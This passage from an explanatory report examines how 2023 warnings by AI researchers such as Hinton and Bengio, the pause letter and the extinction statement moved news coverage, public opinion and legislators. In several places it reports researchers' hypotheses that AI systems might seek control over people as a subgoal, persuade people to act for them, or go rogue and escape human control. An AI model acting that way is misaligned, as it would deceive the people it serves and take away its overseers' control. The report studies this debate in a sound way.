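In a week when the Times wrote unusually often about AI, Congress as a whole sent about 0.87 more tweets on the subject than its usual 6.66, an increase of 13%. The true percentage may be lower, because the study's 1,477 tweets over 156 weeks average about 9.5 a week, which would make the increase about 9%. The article's main text does not explain the difference between the two averages.

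The model pairs articles and tweets from the same week, so it can't show whether the articles prompted the tweets or the tweets prompted the articles. Schiff also ran the comparison in the opposite direction and found that a busy week in Congress went with 1.57 more Times articles, an increase of 8.5%. The evidence for this was slightly stronger than the evidence that the Times influenced Congress. Members of Congress and reporters may have influenced each other, or a hearing, a product launch or a new Chinese strategy may have prompted both. Schiff says that his models leave out such events and that it isn't safe to read the results as cause and effect.

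The figure for the public looks much more one-sided, at 22% from the public to Congress and 2% in the other direction. Schiff takes this as a sign that the public leads Congress and that hidden common causes are less likely. But the p-values for the two directions are almost identical, as expected when both calculations use the same pairs of weeks. The percentages may differ mainly because a handful of congressional tweets can easily rise by a fifth, while tens of thousands of public tweets rarely do. Other evidence is needed to show who moved first.

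### Who moved first

Schiff's other method, vector autoregression (VAR), does look at the order of events. It predicts each group's attention this week from the attention of all three groups in the two weeks before:

C(t) = a₁C(t−1) + a₂C(t−2) + b₁T(t−1) + b₂T(t−2) + d₁P(t−1) + d₂P(t−2) + a constant + e(t)

P is the number of public tweets, and T and P have matching equations. If past Times coverage helps predict congressional tweets even after the model accounts for past congressional tweets, then the coverage came first and may have had an effect. The six weights are hard to interpret one by one, so Schiff raised one series by a standard deviation and traced the equations' predictions for the others over the following weeks.

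By this measure, the public led Congress and not the other way around. Public tweets accounted for about 9 or 10% of the variation in congressional attention. The Times also seemed to lead Congress, but its effect was smaller and the 95% confidence interval included zero, a result Schiff calls "borderline". The data are therefore consistent with either a small influence lasting beyond the week of publication or no such influence. An influence that worked within a day or two would hardly show up in this model, and Schiff had too few congressional tweets to analyse single days.

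In the study, "the public" meant anyone who put #AI in a tweet, which could include companies advertising their products and AI researchers themselves, so it was not a cross-section of Americans. Schiff thinks these people were more interested in innovation than the academics and campaigners who specialised in AI ethics were. A scientist's warning tweeted with the hashtag would be counted among millions of other messages. The Times figures have the same limitation, because an article about a scientist's fears counted the same as one about a company's profits. The study can show whether attention to AI in general spread from one group to another, but it can't isolate the effect of warnings.

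Schiff found no statistically significant influence among the three groups for messages about ethics. But the estimated increase in congressional tweets about ethics after more Times coverage was 13.6%, slightly larger than the 13.1% for AI in general. The ethics estimate was less certain because members of Congress sent only about two tweets on ethics a week, so a real effect of that size could easily go undetected.

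Congress nevertheless became more interested in ethics, which went from almost none of its AI tweets at the start of 2017 to about half by the end of 2019. The share about competition with other countries rose from almost none to about a quarter. The public's share for ethics rose only from about 5 or 6% to 8%, so something other than the public must have caused most of Congress's shift toward ethics. Neither the public nor the Times had any measurable influence on Congress's attention to competition, and Schiff suspects that members were listening to military and foreign policy experts on that subject.

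### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

A field experiment avoids the problem of hidden common causes because it assigns messages at random. Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe one on AI policy in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. They worked with an AI think tank and registered their analysis plan beforehand. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, they sent each of more than 7,300 state legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random. The email contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, only background about the think tank. Each type had one version about technological competition and one about ethics.

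In Schiff and Schiff's summary, one of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Another was about growing competition between the United States and China. The expert emails offered fact sheets instead. All the legislators were invited to a webinar that December, and the researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a fact sheet or story, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

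Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 3 in 100 offices had responded to the control email, a 34% rise would mean that about 4 in 100 responded to a story. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as those about competition, whatever the legislator's party. Offices responded more in states with better-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed any AI laws.

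This is good evidence that the content of a message can make legislators' offices look further into AI, and that experts don't need technical detail to do it. However, both the story and the statistics were about problems that legislators could already recognise. None of the emails was about losing control of AI, which a legislator might have treated as science fiction in 2021. The emails also came straight to the office from a think tank. A warning in a newspaper has to compete with other news, but voters and other politicians read it too, which may put more pressure on a legislator than an email can.

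### From attention to a date

Neither the experiment nor the time series measured whether a law passed. A tweet shows that a member of Congress, or the aide who runs the account, wanted to be seen talking about AI that week. A click shows even less, since it may come from a curious assistant. Tweets and clicks both belong to Signé's agenda window, not the decision window. Without an adoption date, nobody can convert 0.87 tweets a week into months of earlier or later adoption.

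Even a large rise in attention may not produce a law. In 2019, as the share of congressional AI tweets about ethics was rising towards half, members of Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made large companies check their automated systems for bias and other harms. Its supporters had a recognised problem and a written proposal but not enough votes, and the bill expired when the session ended in January 2021.

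An experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to lawmaking, though it was not about AI. He describes it in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. While working for a caucus in the legislature of an unnamed southern state, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills chosen at random. Legislators became more likely to cosponsor a bill after a briefing on it. Cosponsoring is a public commitment and may help the bill advance. But the briefings were private and covered existing bills, whereas a legislator who reads about a scientist's fears usually has no related bill to cosponsor.

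Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that state legislators considered more than 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, while Congress did little. This matters for the calendar test because a state that passed an AI law in 2023 or 2024 may have been working on the subject since well before the famous warnings. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, a political scientist who studied state AI laws from 2018 to 2022 explains that states were less likely to adopt them when unemployment and inflation were rising.

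## Spring 2023: leading AI researchers change their public position

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. By the end of May, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, had publicly changed their minds about how soon the technology might become dangerous. Both cited the progress of language models as a reason. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, but LeCun thought they were wrong. Officials were trying out the same chatbots that spring, so a government that acted soon after a warning may have been reacting to the chatbots rather than to the warning.

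### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but reached the news on 29 March, after an embargoed copy leaked on social media. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not do so quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, audited by independent experts, that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also asked for new regulators, official tracking of the most capable systems, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research, whereas its 2015 open letter had asked only for research.

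Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell, the psychologist Gary Marcus and Bengio all signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. The Decoder counted 1,125 signatories early on, including three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind but nobody from OpenAI. Pranksters had added some fake names to the early list. The total later passed 30,000. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several campaign groups, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

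The letter's central demand was vague because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". On 31 March the institute suggested that a pause could cover training runs above some amount of computation, but it gave no figure. The letter also did not specify who would verify that companies had stopped, or under what law a government could order them to. The institute conceded that its wider proposals would take longer than six months. It did not publish more detailed recommendations until 12 April, so officials who took the letter seriously had hardly any text to work from in the first two weeks.

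### What the signatories wanted

No laboratory announced a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the letter's earliest signatories. Thirty-seven contributed, and the two students spoke to 21 people in person. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority didn't agree with the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read all of it.

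The signatories wanted to draw attention to their concerns. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious in a race that none could leave on its own. Others wanted to reach the public or, like the robot ethicist Alan Winfield, regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference," he said. "Regulators will." They worried mostly about things AI was already doing or soon would do, including producing convincing falsehoods, enabling fraud, attracting the attachment of lonely people, relying on poorly paid data labelers, and giving power to a few companies. Most mentioned job losses. None thought AI could be left entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about how strict regulation should be.

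A few researchers did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build anything stronger than GPT-4. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, described how a system can satisfy its designers' stated goal in a way they didn't foresee. A month later, he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

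The study drew on 37 people who chose to reply, so it cannot show what the other 30,000 signatories thought. Critics had also attacked the letter for weeks before most of the interviews, which may have led some signatories to play down their agreement with it. Still, the study is good evidence against counting each signature as a warning of extinction. A legislator could have found plenty of support among these signatories for rules on fraud or transparency, but much less for rules based on loss of control.

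### What Hinton had said and why he changed his mind

Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He later said he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public before he resigned. The New York Times reported his departure from Google on 1 May, and Hinton quickly clarified that he had not left to attack the company. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported that he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said "has acted very responsibly". He also gave his age, 75, as a reason for leaving.

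Geoffrey Hinton doubted that people could control AI years before he left Google in 2023. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he told Nick Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Asked whether people could control an AI, he replied that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. By 2023 his opinion about control was much the same, but he expected machines to outsmart people sooner. He had thought this was up to 50 years away, and he now tentatively put it at 5 to 20.

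Hinton's reasons came from comparing computers with brains. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Thousands of identical copies of a network can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy has what all of them learned. People have to explain things to one another, which is slow. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) gives this as the reason a chatbot can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He adds that backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each weight to reduce the network's errors, scales better than any learning method yet found for brain-like hardware. For most of his career he had assumed that making networks more like the brain would make them better, but he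 now suspected that they already had a better way of learning than the brain does.

Hinton used a second argument to argue that a clever machine would be dangerous. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports it from a conference talk on 3 May. Hinton said that an AI has no inborn drive to survive or to dominate, but that somebody will sooner or later let AI systems choose their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards the goal they were given. More control is useful for nearly any goal. A system that had read everything Machiavelli wrote might not need a robot body, because it could persuade people to act for it.

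Hinton asked for very little and was, in Signé's terms, a problem broker. He told the New York Times that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it, but he told Lazarus, a writer for The Spectator, that there wasn't "any chance whatsoever of getting a pause" because China would not stop. He wanted scientists to work together on the problem and admitted that he had no simple solution.

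### Bengio's slower change

In 2015, Bengio complained of "fear-mongering" but also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. In later years he spoke publicly about jobs, autonomous weapons and biased data. TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio*, based on an August 2023 interview, describes his "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and the winter and spring he spent adjusting to it.

Bengio's first public explanation for his change of position was mostly about the speed of AI progress. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he would probably not have signed the pause letter a year earlier, and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion. The Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, and he thought the newest models could, at least on the surface. In early May he told the Associated Press, in an article that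 Fortune (2023) carried, that his main concern was people using these systems for cyberattacks and disinformation. He was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but more optimistic, and he worried that simply announcing doom wouldn't help.

Bengio's writing focused more on loss of control from late May, when he described how somebody might build a "rogue" AI that pursues its own goals. In August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he called himself "wrong and short-sighted" for ignoring that his research could be used for harm as well as good, and added that he hadn't paid enough attention to losing control of superhuman AI. He explained that for years the results had seemed far from human abilities and the work purely academic. He also denied ever saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work, the word used in a BBC headline on 31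 May.

Bengio's requests were more specific than Hinton's. He called on governments to register AI developers and supervise them as they supervise drug companies and aircraft makers. His case also depended less on a confident forecast. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) wrote that superhuman AI might take a few years or decades, and argued that the possible harm was large enough to justify acting on a small probability. A cautious official can accept this argument much more easily because it doesn't require choosing between experts' predicted dates.

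### Twenty-two words about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Chinese professors, US congressman Ted Lieu and Eric Horvitz, whose 2008 panel had wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Brown notes that several AAAI leaders had already signed a separate letter that spring calling for collaboration on the promise and risks of AI.

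The Center for AI Safety deliberately left probabilities, dates, mechanisms and policies out of its statement. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that listing 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, and that brevity let people sign who disagreed about the remedies. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries about AI only in private. The center also wanted to create common knowledge, in which each worried researcher knows that others are worried and that the others know it too, which can matter in a field where people fear looking foolish.

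The extinction statement was well designed to raise an issue but not to settle what to do about it. The pause letter had proposed a specific action, which critics could call impractical. The extinction statement avoided that objection by proposing no specific action, so a minister who agreed with all of it could as easily have funded a research grant as a licensing agency.

### The case against the warnings

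LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted "a new renaissance for humanity" (AI Business, *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*). He rejected the idea that machines would dominate people simply because they were smarter. His objection resembles Oren Etzioni's complaint in 2015 that the pessimists confused intelligence with autonomy. Hinton's argument about subgoals is an answer to it, because a system might seek control as a means to other goals without wanting to dominate. LeCun and Hinton disagreed mainly about whether developers can reliably stop a system from seeking control, rather than about dates. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that all three prizewinners had revised their estimates of when AI would reach broad human ability (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). Neither LeCun nor Hinton could settle their disagreement by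 experiment that year, because the machines in question did not yet exist.

Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer and head of the AI company Cohere, called talk of extinction "detached from the reality" of the models and harmful to pragmatic policy work. Researchers in AI ethics agreed that it was harmful but wanted different policies. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team before the company forced her out, told the Associated Press that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women. She was upset that he hadn't spoken up in 2020, when Google pushed out her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models.

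*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the wider dispute. Ethics researchers argued that talk of extinction diverts regulators, money and recruits from people whom AI is already hurting, and that it flatters companies by implying that their products are immensely powerful. Safety researchers replied that attention to one danger needn't come at the expense of the other, and that their critics had dismissed the risk of losing control of AI without a sound argument. The underlying disagreement is about probability, since people who think uncontrollable AI is almost impossible in the foreseeable future will see any effort spent on it as wasted, while people who give it a one in ten chance will not.

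The warners' replies are partly convincing. The pause letter's proposals included audits and liability, which would also help with present harms, and it cited the paper on language models that Gebru had co-written. The institute pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. Hinton told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that misuse by people was the more urgent risk, but that he chose to warn about takeover because the public understood it less well. These replies show that the warners cared about both kinds of harm, but not that journalists and legislators had time for both.

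The charge that the warnings served companies fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. Few people at the leading laboratories signed the letter, which would have interrupted their work, whereas three of their chief executives signed the statement, which committed them to nothing. Altman also supported government licences for makers of the largest models. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), suspected some executives of wanting a "cartel" of approved companies protected from new competitors. An executive can be sincerely afraid and also like a licence that rivals would struggle to get. But commercial motives explain little about Hinton, who gave up a job at Google to speak, or Bengio, who had never worked for a technology giant. LeCun worked for a company whose leaders had not signed the statement.

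### Why a founder's reversal might count for more

In 2015 a reader could dismiss the warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking because they were not AI researchers, but that objection did not apply to Hinton. His reversal also helped because it went against his own interest, casting doubt on his life's work, and because it gave reporters a change of mind to write about. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* reports that Hinton's former media handler at Google warned him that he might overshadow his achievements. Hinton answered that "the best thing you can do with a good reputation is squander it".

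There is some evidence that journalists responded to this. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) reported that Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had all raised alarms, but that insiders' concerns were "attracting particular attention". Hinton received more than a thousand interview requests within months. The New Yorker put a profile of him at the centre of its AI issue. Its ideas editor, Joshua Rothman, explained in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that the magazine chose Hinton because he had believed in neural networks when almost nobody else did, had been proved right, and was now scared. Some officials noticed too. In June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it", a remark that Fisher and Severini criticise for making a divided profession sound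 unanimous.

This evidence does not show how much the speaker's identity affected coverage. Hinton was already famous in his field when he said "no sooner than 2070" in 2015, but that was before ChatGPT made editors care about AI. Outsiders could also still get headlines. When Fortune (2023) reported the pause letter on 29 March, it led with Musk and Wozniak, although Bengio had also signed. A proper test would compare coverage of similar warnings by insiders and outsiders in the same weeks, but no published study seems to have done this.

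Hinton's change of mind is also weaker evidence about the future than its prominence in the news might suggest. He is an authority on how neural networks learn, but by his own account he had badly misjudged how fast they would improve, so there is reason to be cautious about his later predictions of timing too. He has also attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists largely to temperament, describing himself as "mildly depressed".

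## How the news covered the warnings and what audiences took from them

Most people who heard about Hinton's and Bengio's fears heard about them from journalists, so any influence on the public depended on how often journalists reported such warnings and what other AI stories ran beside them. Researchers have counted articles to measure the coverage and run experiments and surveys to find out how readers respond.

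### How much AI coverage there was

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles with AI as a main subject in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. There were very few from 2010 to 2015. The number then rose steadily to a peak in 2019, declined, and surged in 2023. Musk and Hawking therefore gave their 2014 warnings when these newspapers published few such articles, and Hinton left Google during the 2023 surge.

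AI was a small part of the news. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues found 905 articles on text-generating AI in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024, or 0.11% of everything they published. The number of articles peaked in spring 2023.

### Which risks journalists reported

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, they classified 16,312 of these (38%) as reporting a harm or risk, then assigned each of those to one or more risk categories.

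| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | lost jobs, election lies | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy, bias, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance, effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | child abuse material, help with making weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | energy and water use | 1.9% |

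About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, less than 3% of the AI articles in the sample. The share mentioning catastrophic risk would be somewhat higher, because stories about chatbots helping to make chemical or biological weapons were classified as content safety.

GPT-4o made many mistakes in this sorting, scoring 0.60 overall against human coders, where 1 is perfect. Allaham and colleagues therefore kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples that people found. Even if it missed 30% of the existential stories and added no false ones, their true share would be only about 10%. A bigger limitation is that the researchers could retrieve only 26% of the articles they located, largely because of paywalls and dead links. Newspapers with paywalls, including many that officials read, are probably under-represented.

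Existential risk got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9% of articles on AI's harms, and the least in Africa. Outlets on the political right mentioned it more often than those on the left (9.1% versus 6.8%).

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined six countries more closely, using different categories that GPT-4o sorted much more accurately (a score of 0.90). The table gives the shares for the three largest categories.

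| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |

British outlets wrote about malicious use more often than American ones did. But that category includes disinformation and manipulation as well as cyberattacks, so the difference doesn't show that British readers heard more about catastrophe.

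American outlets with different politics often meant different things by the same risk. When covering the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets focused on machines that might wipe out humanity or escape control, while left-wing outlets focused on chatbots with crude guardrails. Right-wing outlets also reported malicious use most often, in 43.1% of their articles, but some of these articles were about officials using AI to "push a leftist agenda". Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-wing outlets, so a few websites could have produced much of this pattern.

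### Whom journalists quoted

Before ChatGPT, journalists relied on a very small group of academics. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned each of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States by September 2019. Ten people received 76.9% of the mentions on the British list, and ten received 70% on the American list. More than half of the academics on each list had never been in the news.

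The researchers found no statistical relation between how often academics were cited and how often the news mentioned them. Ties to industry mattered far more. The 16% of academics who also had a company affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the citations. Company press offices may have promoted them, or companies may have hired people who were already famous. Reporters short of time also return to people who have given them good quotes before, and one British technology journalist admitted to sticking with such people for "maybe too long".

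This concentration helps explain how a few reversals could matter so much. If two or three of the ten most quoted academics change their minds, the public will hear a different message from "AI experts", even if most researchers' views have not changed.

The people quoted after ChatGPT were more varied, at least in Germany. Of the 1,247 quoted speakers Lüders and colleagues identified, 30% were from business, 30% from science and 12% from politics. Elon Musk (33 appearances) and Sam Altman (32) were among the most frequent, but 83% of the people quoted appeared only once. Industry was more dominant at the New York Times. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of the paper's AI articles from January to March 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. Reporters tended to call these employees "experts"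 and, in one article, called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

The German study also contains rare evidence of how one warning may have affected coverage. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, the newspapers mostly quoted people who used the chatbot or felt its effects. In April 2023, people who develop AI made up 35% of the speakers and people assessing its ethics 18%, while users fell to 15%. The shift did not last long. Lüders and colleagues think the pause letter may have changed the subject from a handy tool to a possibly dangerous technology. But GPT-4 had come out two weeks before the letter reached the news, and its release could also have led reporters to quote more developers.

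In Sweden, the people trying to put AI on the agenda through newspaper opinion pieces were most often academics. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Academics wrote 31, people in companies 15 and politicians 14. Three coders judged that 31 of the 74 pieces argued mainly about short-term risks, such as unreliable facial recognition, and that 11 argued about long-term or existential ones. The rest made no central argument about risk.

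No Swedish politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. The pieces on it came mostly from mathematicians, philosophers and economists, and one author wrote all four by mathematicians. Sweden in 2023 therefore looked rather like the English-speaking world in 2015, when most of the famous warnings came from outside the field. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, wasn't a neutral observer, since she had co-written a piece arguing that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, but her colleagues coded that piece.

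### Too little alarm or too much?

In the week of the extinction statement, a writer for CNN's media newsletter complained that news organisations had treated it as "just another headline". The writer noted that some major outlets had no article about it on their homepages, and said the calm seemed like that of early 2020, when newsrooms watched the coronavirus spread without much urgency.

Other critics thought there was far too much alarm. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked people to discuss actual risks instead. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote in a tweet reprinted in CJR's *Q&A* (2023) that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told CJR that the warnings would be useful if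 they got governments to start managing the technology.

The counts support CNN's writer on the amount of coverage. Extinction was a minor theme, far behind jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination, and most AI articles reported no harm. The figures also fit earlier research that Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, summarised for journalists in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024). He cited a review of 30 studies, most of which had found largely positive coverage with an economic slant. In Britain in 2018, nearly 60% of AI articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements.

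The counts have weaknesses as a test of the complaints. They average almost three years, so they would hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction dominated the news. They also give a front-page interview the same weight as a passing mention on page 20, although McCombs and Shaw had found that prominence matters. Counting also cannot determine how much coverage extinction deserved, and people who think extinction quite likely will find 7% much too low.

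The evidence on whether individual stories were sensationalist is mixed. Nielsen accepts that there is plenty of lurid reporting about killer robots. But Vicsek and colleagues read 208 articles from the three American dailies in the year to June 2022 and found a cautious tone, with more about current uses than speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI product were its own developers or sellers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similar study of leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers up to September 2023, which found that reporters were fascinated by ChatGPT but more critical than the usual complaints about hype suggest.

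### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the ethics researchers' charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

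The extinction headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the 0.12-point rise could easily be chance once the analysis allows for the large number of hypotheses tested.

One result did suggest that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction (p = 0.051). The third experiment, which was larger but recruited only Americans, found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophic ones,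 and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both kinds of risk, but readers don't have to divide a fixed number of hours or dollars between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, notes that the experiments leave open whether warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines in one sitting, whereas the critics were worried about months of coverage.

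These experiments also do not show whether a warning has more effect when a famous scientist gives it. Mitts and Raviv (2024) came closer to testing this in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. In a representative American survey, they randomly varied the content of the messages and who delivered them, then measured support for regulating AI. The messages were about racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models, so the study could not test a warning of extinction such as Hinton's.

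### Surveys before and after a warning

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, surveyed 350 Americans using real news coverage of AI and human extinction. It chose seven articles or videos from outlets including The Economist, CNN, Time and Fox News, and showed each to 50 people. Participants named the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, then read or watched their item and answered again.

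By this measure, awareness of AI as a threat rose in 52% of those who saw The Economist's item, in 48% for CNN, CNBC and one of the Time articles, and in about 30% for the two Fox items. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The group concluded that trusted outlets persuade people better. But with 50 people per item, the gap between 52% and 48% is two people, and people who trust The Economist may differ from Fox viewers in other ways.

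The larger problem is that the Existential Risk Observatory reported no control group. AI is an obvious answer for people who have just read about it causing extinction and are asked again what might cause extinction. The survey shows that people understood the articles, but it doesn't show whether they were still worried a week later.

Before they read anything, 12.3% of participants in April 2023, after the pause letter, mentioned AI among their three likely causes of extinction. In a similar survey in December 2022, only 6.9% did. (The group described this as growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%.) The increase came within five months of ChatGPT's release, and at least 80% of the April participants had heard of the chatbot, so the survey can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product.

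### Extinction against jobs and children

By 2025 some campaigners had decided that warnings of extinction were the wrong way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans that October. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas ordinary ratings let them call everything important.

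Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and were worst or second worst in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which suggests that warnings of catastrophe can move people if they can picture how it would happen.

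Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, drawing on psychology, that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The results of the message test fit these explanations but don't show that they are correct. The test also ranked messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked one might still persuade more people than no message would. Most of the researchers worked for organisations with an interest in what mobilises people, but their result is more credible because it was unwelcome to many people in AI safety.

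They also distinguish between being concerned about AI and seeing it as a priority. In polls they cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But when the team surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. American web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 letters, and searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

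If voters are worried but care more about other things, politicians risk little by ignoring them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that on such issues elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. That leaves room for both scientists and company lobbyists to influence officials directly rather than through public pressure.

### The missing link to official decisions

The studies above trace warnings from scientists to newspapers, or from newspapers to readers. Hardly any research follows warnings as far as a government decision. Schiff's comparison of the Times with congressional tweets ended in 2019 and didn't separate scientists' warnings from other AI news.

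Recent research looks more directly at officials but less at the press. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six hearings on AI that a US Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It classifies the witnesses and identifies recurring narratives about AI to look for signs of industry influence. This can show which ideas senators heard, but not whether they had already read about them in a newspaper or whether news coverage led the subcommittee to invite a particular scientist.

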